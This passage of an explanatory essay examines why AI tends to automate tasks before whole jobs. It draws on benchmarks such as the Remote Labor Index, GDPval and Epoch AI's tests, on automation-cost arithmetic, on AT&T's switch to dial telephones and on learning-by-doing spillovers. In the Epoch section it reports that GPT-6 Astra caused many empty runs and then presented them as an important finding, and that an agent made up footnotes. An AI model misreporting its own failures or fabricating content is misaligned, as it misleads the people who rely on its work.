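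The argument therefore applies to whole jobs only if some jobs consist of similar tasks, and there are good reasons to expect that some do. A large employer with enough work of one kind can give it to the same people all day, as companies did with typing pools and telephone exchanges. A job with few tasks is also more likely to contain only easy ones. If each task independently has a 30 per cent chance of being easy, about two of the 800 occupations would contain only easy tasks at five tasks per job, compared with none at 20. But the wholesaler's accounts office is too small to divide its work this way, and most of its clerks both type invoices and argue with suppliers.

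Even in work that suits machines well, success rates can vary a great deal between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents working alone on parts of the company's research succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If those successes were independent, agents given one task of each kind would complete all three about 7 per cent of the time.

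### The occupations of 1950

The best-known historical check is by the economist James Bessen, who in 2016 traced the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Most still existed. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, and a few because another technology made them obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributed only one disappearance, that of the lift operator, largely to automation.

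Lift operators fit the arithmetic well. Most of their work was one task, moving the car to the right floor, and building owners could do without the rest, such as announcing the floors. Few other occupations on the list consisted so completely of one task.

Bessen's count is arguably too strict a test of automation, because an occupation stays on the census list as long as some people still do it. Automation can remove most of the workers without removing the title. The count also ends in 2010, before models that learn from examples had spread widely. It is strong evidence that 60 years of automation hardly ever eliminated an occupation, but it gives only a weak indication of how much work machines took over.

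### Frey and Osborne against Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn

A dispute among economists in the 2010s depended on the same question of bundles. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical program to predict those labels from nine O*NET characteristics, such as finger dexterity and persuasion, and used it to give each of 702 occupations one probability of computerisation. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks got 98 per cent.

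Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in a 2016 OECD paper that people with the same job title do different things. They estimated the risk for each worker instead of each occupation, using an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work. The share of US jobs at high risk fell to 9 per cent, which was also the average across 21 OECD countries. Only 24 per cent of the bookkeeping clerks could do their work with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The wholesaler's clerks would mostly belong to the other 76 per cent.

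Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn started from Frey and Osborne's ratings and worked out how those ratings related to the tasks that individual workers reported, so their reply did not depend on a more pessimistic view of machines. Most of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent therefore comes from how the two studies treated jobs, much like the gap between 240 occupations and none in the arithmetic above. Frey and Osborne objected that the lower estimate also drew on workers' characteristics, such as their education, which make no difference to what a machine can do. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it does not affect the bookkeeping figures.

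Both estimates also depended on what a small group of experts in the early 2010s thought machines would be able to do, a weakness that better data on jobs could not remove. Researchers can now give machines the work and check the results.

### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the research group Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the researchers recruited 358 freelancers from the hiring platform Upwork and narrowed 550 projects to 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Half of the projects took more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

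For each project, an AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three trained reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. This procedure gave 94.4 per cent agreement. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 15.8 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder and others reported 16.1 per cent at the time, but both organisations that run the index now list 15.8. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best rate today is probably higher.

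Some of the increase came from giving the agents more resources. In 2025 each agent had $30 of computing per project. In July 2026 each had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A separate agent also reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The later figure is more realistic, because a company trying to replace a freelancer would provide similar resources. But the sixfold rise overstates how much the models themselves improved.

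The failures in the original test were often basic. Reviewers judged 45.6 per cent of the failed projects to be of poor quality, and 35.7 per cent were incomplete, with truncated videos or missing files. A project could fail for several reasons. The successes clustered in a few kinds of work: making sound effects, separating vocals from music, creating logos and advertisements, writing reports, and retrieving data. This clustering supports the argument, because a freelancer who makes only sound effects has a job much closer to the 240 in the arithmetic than an architect has.

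Models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. Models could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. Mertens and colleagues also found that length made little difference on text tasks. An employer looking for easy work to automate should therefore not start by looking for quick work.

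The researchers also tried replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge. They adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25 and 8.33 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that was supposed to lie behind it was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file, and current agents are weak at operating such software. One shared weakness can thus hold back many otherwise different projects, as poor understanding of prose once did in office work.

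### Single pieces of work: GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers smaller pieces of more occupations. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), researchers collected around 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors that each account for more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Each task has a definite product, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. Experts compare the model's version with a professional's and decide which is better.

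Models caught up with human experts on GDPval within months. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with them but that the economic effects of AI remained muted. A company that had treated GDPval as a list of 44 occupations would have expected most of them to be disappearing.

Scores on the original tasks may now also overstate the models' ability. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, lists five 2026 models that score 78.6 to 86.0 per cent on the original tasks but only 57.8 to 65.3 per cent on its own extended version. Fable 5 has the lowest score of the five on the original and the highest on the extension. Developers may have tuned their models to the published tasks, or the extension may be harder, and these scores are not enough to tell which. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that the field needs new tests.

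OpenAI itself has moved on to testing models on longer work. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval that uses projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

### One employer's work: Epoch AI

Epoch AI's researchers have tested models on their own jobs. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, started in February 2026 with three tasks: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing an article from survey data, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The models failed at all three. The rebuilt page worked, but many of its predictions were wrong. Copying the article takes Ho about two hours of tedious clicking. The agent that got furthest transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

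A larger test followed in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Six models each received roughly what a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Graders marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, so a score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

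Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against concluding that Epoch is 65 per cent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and a colleague who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

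In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round with six models. None met the standard for employees on any task, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

That result needs careful interpretation, since the researchers dropped a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always consist of work that models can't do. The chart-making task supports premise 2 as a claim about tasks, because it shows that one task was easy even in a small research organisation whose work varies a good deal.

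### From separate tasks to a worker

The three measures use different units of work, which accounts for much of the spread in their results.

| Measure | What the model has to do | Best result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance project from a brief | 15.8 per cent of projects accepted (July 2026) | Physical work, talking to clients, results that take months to judge, and 41 of Upwork's 64 fields |
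| GDPval, original tasks | Produce one document or design | 86.0 per cent, on Mercor's list (2026) | Deciding what needs doing, finding the context, and what happens after delivery |
| Epoch AI's test | Do a staff member's task with a new employee's context | 65 per cent of requirements met on average, no task fully (October 2026) | Other employers, feedback from colleagues, and the tasks that models have already mastered |

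The index's mix of projects biases it in both directions. A project that a client could post on Upwork could already be separated from other people's work, and someone had written down what the client wanted. Much of an employee's work is never separated or specified like this, so the index probably makes replacing a worker look easier than it is. But it may also make replacement look harder by including a lot of 3D design, video and architecture, which are hard for models that struggle with visual software, and by leaving out customer service, which machines already do in part.

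Success on a project depends on its parts much as the ease of a job depends on its tasks. One project in the index asks for a dimensioned floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and good pictures wouldn't make up for a wrong floor plan. Suppose each project has five such parts and a model gets each part right 48 per cent of the time, independently. It would complete about 2.5 per cent of projects. If it got each part right 69 per cent of the time, it would complete about 16 per cent. Real projects are less regular, but the example shows how a moderate improvement in the parts could produce a sixfold rise like the one the index recorded.

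Tests that score both partial progress and finished tasks show a similar gap. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 464*, Clark describes OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 computer tasks that typically take a person about 1.6 hours each. In mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8 per cent with credit for partial progress and 20.6 per cent when only finished tasks counted. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 came first in another 2026 test, made up of 91 knowledge-work tasks, but fully solved only 3 per cent of them.

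Partial success might still be useful if the faults were obvious, but The Decoder adds that they become harder to spot as models improve. Weaker models overlook files or return something unusable, which anyone can see. Stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a person would find only by combining several documents. Whoever receives such work has to check all of it, and checking it properly takes much of the skill the model was supposed to replace.

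Replacing a worker also requires consistent results, and an average score can hide inconsistency. IBTimes UK reports on AA-AnalystAgent, a test in which models find and calculate figures from real spreadsheets and reports. A question counts only if the model answers it correctly on five separate attempts. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 62.5 per cent of the questions. The wholesaler would not keep even a fast clerk who was unreliable on three-eighths of the supplier totals.

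Even a model that mastered every task on a list might not replace the person whose job the list describes. Ho expects the job to change as models take over parts of it. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews mainly by writing questions beforehand. If a model wrote better questions, the quality of an interview would depend more on good follow-ups, and Ho would spend more effort on those. Epoch would have had little reason to list follow-up questions as a task before then. Ho also suspects that people are bad at predicting which tasks will be the last obstacles, so a forecast that treats a job as one known task will tend to predict automation too early.

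This objection is weaker when many people do similar work. If ten clerks each spend 30 per cent of their time typing invoices, the typing takes up as much time as three full-time clerks have. If software takes over the typing and the amount of other work stays the same, seven clerks could do the rest, even though no clerk's entire job has been automated. Whether the wholesaler can manage with seven depends on how easily the clerks can take on one another's tasks. A colleague can fairly easily take over chasing late payments, but settling a short delivery is harder to hand over if only one clerk knows the supplier's driver. A company with a single accounts clerk has no other clerk to take on the remaining tasks.

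## Why an easily programmed task may still be left to people

A company with only one accounts clerk may also leave invoice typing to that clerk because it has too few invoices to justify the cost of the software. Premise 3 is that automating easy tasks saves money, so companies do it. Either part can be wrong, since a task that is easy to program may still cost more to automate than to leave with a person, and a company may take decades to automate a task even when the savings look large.

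### When automation pays

A firm saves money by automating a task when F/N + r + e < w. F is the yearly fixed cost of building the system, connecting it to the firm's other software and maintaining it, and N is the number of pieces of work in a year. The running cost per piece is r, which includes the time of anyone who checks the result. The expected cost of errors per piece is e, the chance of a mistake that a person would not have made multiplied by the damage it does. A person's wage cost per piece is w.

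Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour and types 20 invoices an hour, so w is $1.50. Software costs 5 cents an invoice to run. It also makes one more mistake per 100 invoices than the clerk does, and each mistake costs $20 to correct, which adds an average of 20 cents an invoice. Before fixed costs, the software therefore saves $1.25 an invoice. If a custom system costs $500,000 a year, it saves money only for a firm that handles more than 400,000 invoices a year. The wholesaler, whose clerks type for 300 hours a month, handles 72,000 a year.

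Suppose a software company builds one invoice reader on a general model, also for $500,000 a year, and shares the cost among 500 customers. Each pays $1,000 a year for the reader and spends another $17,000 connecting it to its own ledger and maintaining the connection.

| Firm | Invoices a year | Cost per invoice with a clerk | With a custom system | With the shared reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
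| National distributor | 1,000,000 | $1.50 | $0.75 | $0.27 |
| Wholesaler | 72,000 | $1.50 | $7.19 | $0.50 |
| Small shop | 5,000 | $1.50 | $100.25 | $3.85 |

The shared reader makes automation worthwhile for the wholesaler but not for the shop, because each firm still pays for its own connection. The shop would need about 14,400 invoices a year to break even. It would need fewer if the maker of its ledger software built the reader in, because the cost of the connection would then also be spread across customers.

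A larger volume of work does not reduce the cost of errors per piece. If each extra mistake cost $200, perhaps because the company paid a supplier twice and never got the money back, errors would add $2 to every invoice, and automating without checks would not pay for a firm of any size. For 50 cents an entry, the wholesaler could have someone spend a minute checking each one. If the checker caught about two-thirds of the extra mistakes, the shared reader would still be cheaper than typing.

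### How much visual work was worth automating

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an early estimate of how often the condition holds for computer vision, which is software that interprets images. One example is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking that ingredients haven't spoiled. A camera and a trained model could do the checking, but this would save only about $14,000 a year. Using figures from a single earlier project, the paper estimates that a full custom system would cost about $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain.

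For the 2024 paper "Beyond AI Exposure", researchers picked out 420 visual tasks from O*NET and asked people familiar with the work how accurate a replacement would have to be. They then estimated what a system that accurate would cost and compared it with the wages firms paid for the task. The tasks that firms would save money by automating accounted for only 23 per cent of the pay for visual tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 per cent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

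These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each firm builds its own system. With one system per task for the whole country, the share rose from 23 to 88 per cent, and sharing systems within each industry produced most of that gain. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sharing would happen quickly. Vendors have to win customers one at a time, firms may refuse to hand over the images needed for training, and a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans.

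With data and computing assumed to be free and only a small engineering team needed, the share worth automating by single firms rose only to 49 per cent. This may be the study's most useful result for premise 3, because it suggests that about half of this work, by pay, is done in amounts too small to justify even a modest project.

The first study counted only systems good enough to replace a person on the whole task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) also covered cases where firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to staff. This is often cheaper because each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. In one calculation, a small training run replaced 80 per cent of human effort on a task with two possible answers, and a run with four times the data and a model 20 times larger replaced 91 per cent. On a task with 500 possible answers,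 the same two runs replaced 35 and 75 per cent.

For single firms, Li and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of the pay for visual tasks was worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The two studies estimated the cost of accuracy differently, so the drop from 23 per cent doesn't show a trend. When firms in the same industry group shared a system, the share worth automating was 96.7 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome and not a stage on the way to full automation. But when they calculated the costs of a system shared by the whole economy, full automation was the cheapest choice for 95.8 per cent of the pay, so their conclusion holds only as long as firms don't share systems widely.

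### What cheaper models change

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that computing would get 22 per cent cheaper each year. The price of using language models has fallen far faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

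The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older, from 66 per cent a quarter at first to 32 per cent two years later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reported a somewhat slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year and pointed out that much of the progress on benchmarks came from more costly models. A firm whose task needs the newest model may therefore gain little from falling prices. Most firms also do not keep switching to the cheapest model that meets their needs. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report from Pplware, also mentions this limit of the Epoch AI estimate.

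Even a 13-fold fall makes little difference for the wholesaler. It would cut the running cost of an invoice from 5 cents to less than half a cent, and the total from 50 cents to about 45. The small shop would pay $3.80 instead of $3.85 and would still be better off with a clerk. When Svanberg and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time, they similarly found that the price of computing mattered little, while engineering, data and the required accuracy mattered more.

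Cheaper models matter most where running costs are high, as with agents that work for hours. A 13-fold fall in price would cut the $150 allowed to the best agent for each Remote Labor Index project to about $12, compared with $200 for the median freelancer.

Better general models can also reduce the fixed cost if they do a task well without special training. Svanberg and colleagues thought general models unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely, partly because they expected progress to slow. Progress has not slowed as they expected, but their other reason, that some tasks depend on private data, still applies. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A general model might now do this from a catalogue, but someone would still have to prepare the catalogue and connect the model to the ordering system. Brookings' *The last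 mile problem in AI* describes such adaptation to each business as the main reason so much technically feasible work was not worth automating.

### The telephone operators

Connecting a telephone call is easy to specify, since the number determines which two lines to join. Yet AT&T, the dominant telephone company in the United States, did not close the last manual exchange in its network until 89 years after a machine for the job was invented. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why.

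Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic telephone switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and diverted Strowger's calls. In later versions, turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange to connect the call. Some small independent companies adopted the system early, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. AT&T opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

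AT&T had strong reasons to automate faster. A network with n subscribers has n(n−1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion pairs. As cities grew, AT&T needed more and better operators. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the country, and operators made up over half its workforce. The company also had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

Part of the delay was technical. In tests in the early 1900s, automatic equipment neither saved much money nor improved the service, and AT&T did not recommend it for large cities until 1917, when its engineers expected it to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent. The 89 years therefore overstate how long AT&T left the task to people after it became cheap to automate.

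The rest of the first delay came from how much else depended on the operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who didn't know a number. To do without them, AT&T had to replace telephones, rewire or rebuild exchanges, print new directories, hire mechanics and teach the public to dial. Callers in large cities had been asking for exchanges by name, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits on the dial to let people dial the start of the name. Regulators also had to approve changes in telephone rates.

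Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might refuse to automate just one easily programmed task. Suppose an activity costs 1.00 to carry out, less 0.20 if its two tasks use the same technology and less 0.15 for each task that a machine does. With people doing both tasks, the cost is 0.80. Automating only one raises the cost to 0.85, because the firm loses the 0.20 saving from using the same technology and gains only 0.15 from the machine. Automating both lowers the cost to 0.50. Even a free machine for one task would therefore not be worth using. The firm has to change the whole system, which is worthwhile only if the total saving covers the cost of converting everything.

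Once AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, the order in which it converted cities depended largely on the size of the local market. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least partly switched to dial service, compared with 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 per cent of smaller places. The wholesaler faced the same problem, but large cities also had more to gain from automation because manual switching cost more per call as the network grew. Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it finally switched.

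Feigenbaum and Gross think regulation is an unlikely explanation for AT&T's slow automation. A regulated monopoly may have less pressure to cut costs, but regulators let the company justify higher rates by its capital spending, which included equipment. Automation took even longer where the state ran the telephones, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia.

These dates also make the automation of most of the work look slower than it was. Dial service reached 32 per cent of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, about two decades after Norfolk. AT&T spent the last few decades converting small exchanges. The first two decades matter more for the argument about feedback, because they brought most of the savings and experience. AT&T learned from the early conversions, and exchanges that switched later benefited.

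In cities of up to 100,000 people, the change to dial service cut the number of operators by nearly half. Telephone companies kept some for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and hired more clerks and mechanics. Total employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30 per cent. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that a decade later, the women who had been operators were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Young women who entered the labour market later were no less likely to have a job, because growth in clerical and service work made up for the lost operator jobs.

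### Rebuilding organisations around AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In a 2026 lecture published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: better models, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation, in which organisations change how they work. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun.

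Narayanan's main precedent is the electric factory. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric source but kept the belts and gears that carried power around the building, and they gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, and to reorganise factories, training and hiring around that fact.

Software engineers adopted AI early, and their work may show the same limit. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of an engineer's work, and that the rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for the result. If AI did that third instantly and changed nothing else, an engineer would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast.

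Narayanan also argues that reliability has improved much less than ability. Across models released over about two years, ability scores rose sharply, but measures of reliability, such as whether a model gets the same result each time, rose only 5 or 10 percentage points. Suppose software enters 70 per cent of the wholesaler's invoices correctly. If it always succeeds with the same suppliers, the company can automate those suppliers' invoices and leave the rest to the clerks. If the failures are unpredictable, someone has to check every invoice.

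The usual reply is that people have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity or dial telephones. Narayanan accepts that software engineers adopted coding agents very quickly. In a 2026 Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed American adults, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. Unlike a telephone exchange, an AI assistant needs no new building. Anyone with a web browser can start using one, often without their employer's involvement, so the fixed cost is close to zero.

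Electricity also got cheaper more slowly than AI has. American household electricity prices fell only about 5 per cent a year between 1892 and 1973, according to figures Pplware took from Epoch AI's report, so the 40 years that factories needed are a poor guide to how long AI will take. But Narayanan's argument doesn't depend on price, since owners who could easily afford electric motors still had to learn how to arrange a factory around them.

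The survey result is evidence of automation as well as assistance, because another person used to do the work. It does not show how much work coworkers stopped doing or whether any of them lost a job. The worker who delegates also still has to write the request and judge the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that early adoption is fast, which Narayanan doesn't dispute, but weak evidence about adaptation.

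The wholesaler's clerks could start using a software assistant tomorrow to draft letters to customers who pay late. But for software to pay suppliers without a clerk, the company would have to give it access to the bank account, decide who answers to the auditors for a wrong payment, and find a way to record what the clerks now remember about late deliveries.

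## How improvements pass from one industry to another

If the wholesaler lets software pay its suppliers, its staff and the vendor's engineers will gain know-how that should make the next company's project quicker. Premise 4 depends partly on such know-how, and premise 5 depends on its spreading to other kinds of work. When work in one industry produces a gain in another, economists call the gain a spillover. They have measured spillovers in factories for decades, so the argument can be compared with their findings.

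### Learning by doing

Learning by doing is the fall in cost, or the rise in quality, that comes with accumulated production. The classic measurement is from 1936, when T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, compared the labour that went into an airframe with the number the factory had built. Each time the cumulative number doubled, labour cost per aircraft fell by about 20 per cent. If L is the share by which cost falls at each doubling, the cost of the nth unit is

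C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where 2^(−b) = 1 − L.

For a 20 per cent fall with each doubling of production, b is about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. After eight aircraft, the next 20 per cent fall takes eight more, but after 800 it takes 800 more, so improvement slows unless production keeps growing. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* notes that Wright stated the rule for the average labour cost of all the aircraft built. Later writers often apply it to the cost of the latest unit, and over long runs both costs fall at the same rate.

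The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced learning by doing into the theory of economic growth in 1962. One of his examples was the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where output per hour rose by about 2 per cent a year for 15 years without any new investment. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, Arrow thought that people learn by solving new problems, and that repeating an old one soon teaches them little. This suggests that a vendor that handles many kinds of paperwork should learn more than one that installs the same invoice reader a thousand times.

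The formula describes a pattern without establishing its cause. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright avoided calling the result a learning curve and gave three explanations, only one of which was clearly learning. For example, large orders also justify better tooling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that governments have often treated the relationship as causal when subsidising an industry to push its costs down. Causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

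### Ten industries that share what they learn

Taken at face value, the formula gives a simple case for variety. Suppose ten industries automate the same amount of work, and their costs fall by 20 per cent each time their experience doubles. If they pool everything they learn, each has ten times the experience it would have alone, so its costs are 10^(−0.32), or about 48 per cent, of what they would otherwise be.

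Industries rarely share everything they learn, so the table shows what happens if each one learns fully from its own work and only partly from the work of the other nine.

| How much a unit of others' work teaches, compared with one's own | Effective experience | Cost compared with learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 100% |
| One-tenth as much | 1.9 | 81% |
| One-third as much | 4 | 64% |
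| Half as much | 5.5 | 58% |
| Just as much | 10 | 48% |

Sharing at the one-third level brings more than two-thirds of the possible saving in work, but the saving happens only once. As ten industries grow together, they continue to need the same percentage of the work they would need separately, and each further doubling still takes as much work as all the work before it.

An industry new to automation gains far more from other industries' experience than an established one does. Suppose vendors have completed 1,000 invoice projects and nobody has yet automated delivery disputes. If vendors learn one-third as much about disputes from each invoice project as they would from a dispute project, the first dispute project costs about 15 per cent of what it would cost without that earlier work. Even if they learn only a hundredth as much, it costs 46 per cent. Know-how from easy tasks could therefore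 bring the cost of automating a harder task below the wage it has to beat.

Two assumptions make this look better than it is. The formula applies learning to the whole cost, but some costs may be specific to each customer. The wholesaler paid $1,000 a year for a shared invoice reader and $17,000 to connect and maintain it. If pooled learning cut the reader's price to 48 per cent of its original level and did nothing for the connection, the wholesaler would save $520 out of $18,000. The formula also assumes that someone can do the new task at some price, so it doesn't cover tasks that no machine can yet do.

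### How far learning travels in factories

The best-measured case is the manufacture of memory chips. Up to 90 per cent of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and with experience the share can fall below 10 per cent. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) tracked seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 using each company's quarterly shipments. Costs fell by about 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubled. A company learned three times as much from making another chip itself as from a chip made by a competitor (the one-third row of the table). It learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones.

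Learning carried over much less well from one generation of chips to the next. American industry groups had called memory chips a "technology driver", meaning that experience with them would lower the cost of later chips of all kinds. Irwin and Klenow found only marginally significant carry-over in two of the seven generations and none in the last two. This weakens the case for premise 5, since the step from one memory chip to its successor is much smaller than the step from typing invoices to settling disputes.

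Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, which uses data from 2004 to 2019 on foundries, the plants that make chips for other companies to sell. They estimate learning of about 22 per cent, part of which passed from one manufacturing technology to another within the same foundry. They also found large spillovers between countries, and their estimate of learning was much lower when they left these out. The results may differ from those for memory chips because a foundry works for many designers, who also place orders with other foundries, so solutions can spread in several ways.

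Goldberg and colleagues stress that companies choose whether to share this knowledge, which they can do through licences, joint research and hiring. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery attribute falling costs inside a plant to deliberate work on reducing faults. They also found that engineers lost some of the knowledge when they moved a new process away from where they had developed it.

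Know-how also fades. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studies a commercial aircraft maker whose costs did not follow Wright's rule, which predicts that costs fall steadily as total output grows. A model in which experience loses value over time fitted the data much better, and only some of the company's experience carried over to its later aircraft. If a long time passes between automating an easy task and attempting a harder one, the people who learned the most may have left.

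### Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars

Know-how passes between industries most easily when their products need the same operations. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) is the standard account of this. Machine tools, such as lathes and drills, cut metal into parts for other machines.

In the early nineteenth century, American factories built most of their own machinery. Some of their workshops then began selling to other companies, and a textile machine shop in Lowell, Massachusetts, was building locomotives by the 1830s. Because freight was expensive, a workshop usually made many kinds of machines for customers nearby. After about 1840 the railways widened the market, and toolmakers could specialise in one or two types of machine.

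A specialist could survive only if several industries bought the same tool. They did, because makers of rifles, sewing machines and bicycles all had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal, and all met the same problems with heat, friction, vibration and feeding the metal to the cutter. Rosenberg called this "technological convergence". The solutions passed through the toolmakers from one industry to the next:

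| Tool or method | Early use | Later uses |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard's lathe, which copies irregular shapes | Wooden gunstocks | Lasts, the foot-shaped blocks that shoemakers work on |
| Die forging, which hammers hot metal into a shaped mould | Gun parts at Harper's Ferry by 1827, later at Colt | Sewing machines from 1856 |
| Turret lathe, which holds several cutting tools on a revolving head | Gun parts | Sewing machines, bicycle wheel hubs, locomotive crankpins |
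| Universal milling machine | Twist drills, at the request of a wartime rifle maker | Toolmaking in many industries |
| Grinding machine | Sewing machine parts | Bicycle ball bearings, car crankshafts |

Grinding machines spread from sewing machine manufacturing to bicycles and then cars. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) describes how Henry Leland, who ran the sewing machine department at the Rhode Island company Brown and Sharpe, persuaded its founder in the 1870s that a machine for grinding straight and tapered parts would sell widely. Bicycle makers later needed hardened steel balls of identical size, which only grinding could produce. Charles Norton, who had developed Brown and Sharpe's grinding machines, left to form a company that made heavier ones for cars. His crankshaft grinder reportedly did in 15 minutes what had taken skilled workers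 five hours.

Manufacturers also moved from one product to another. In 1878 Albert Pope made the first Columbia bicycles in a corner of a sewing machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut. By 1905 many companies that had made only bicycles in 1900 were making mostly cars.

Workers carried much of the know-how from one industry to another. *'Glorious Times'* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2009) explains that most of what engineers knew about metals, lubricants and controls was tacit. Thomson traced 106 prominent Brown and Sharpe workers and found that almost 70 per cent left for other companies. They worked at 91 companies in all, and 11 of them went into cars and tractors, including Leland, who became president of Cadillac. Brown and Sharpe used only a fifth of the patents these workers received, so most of the later inventions helped others.

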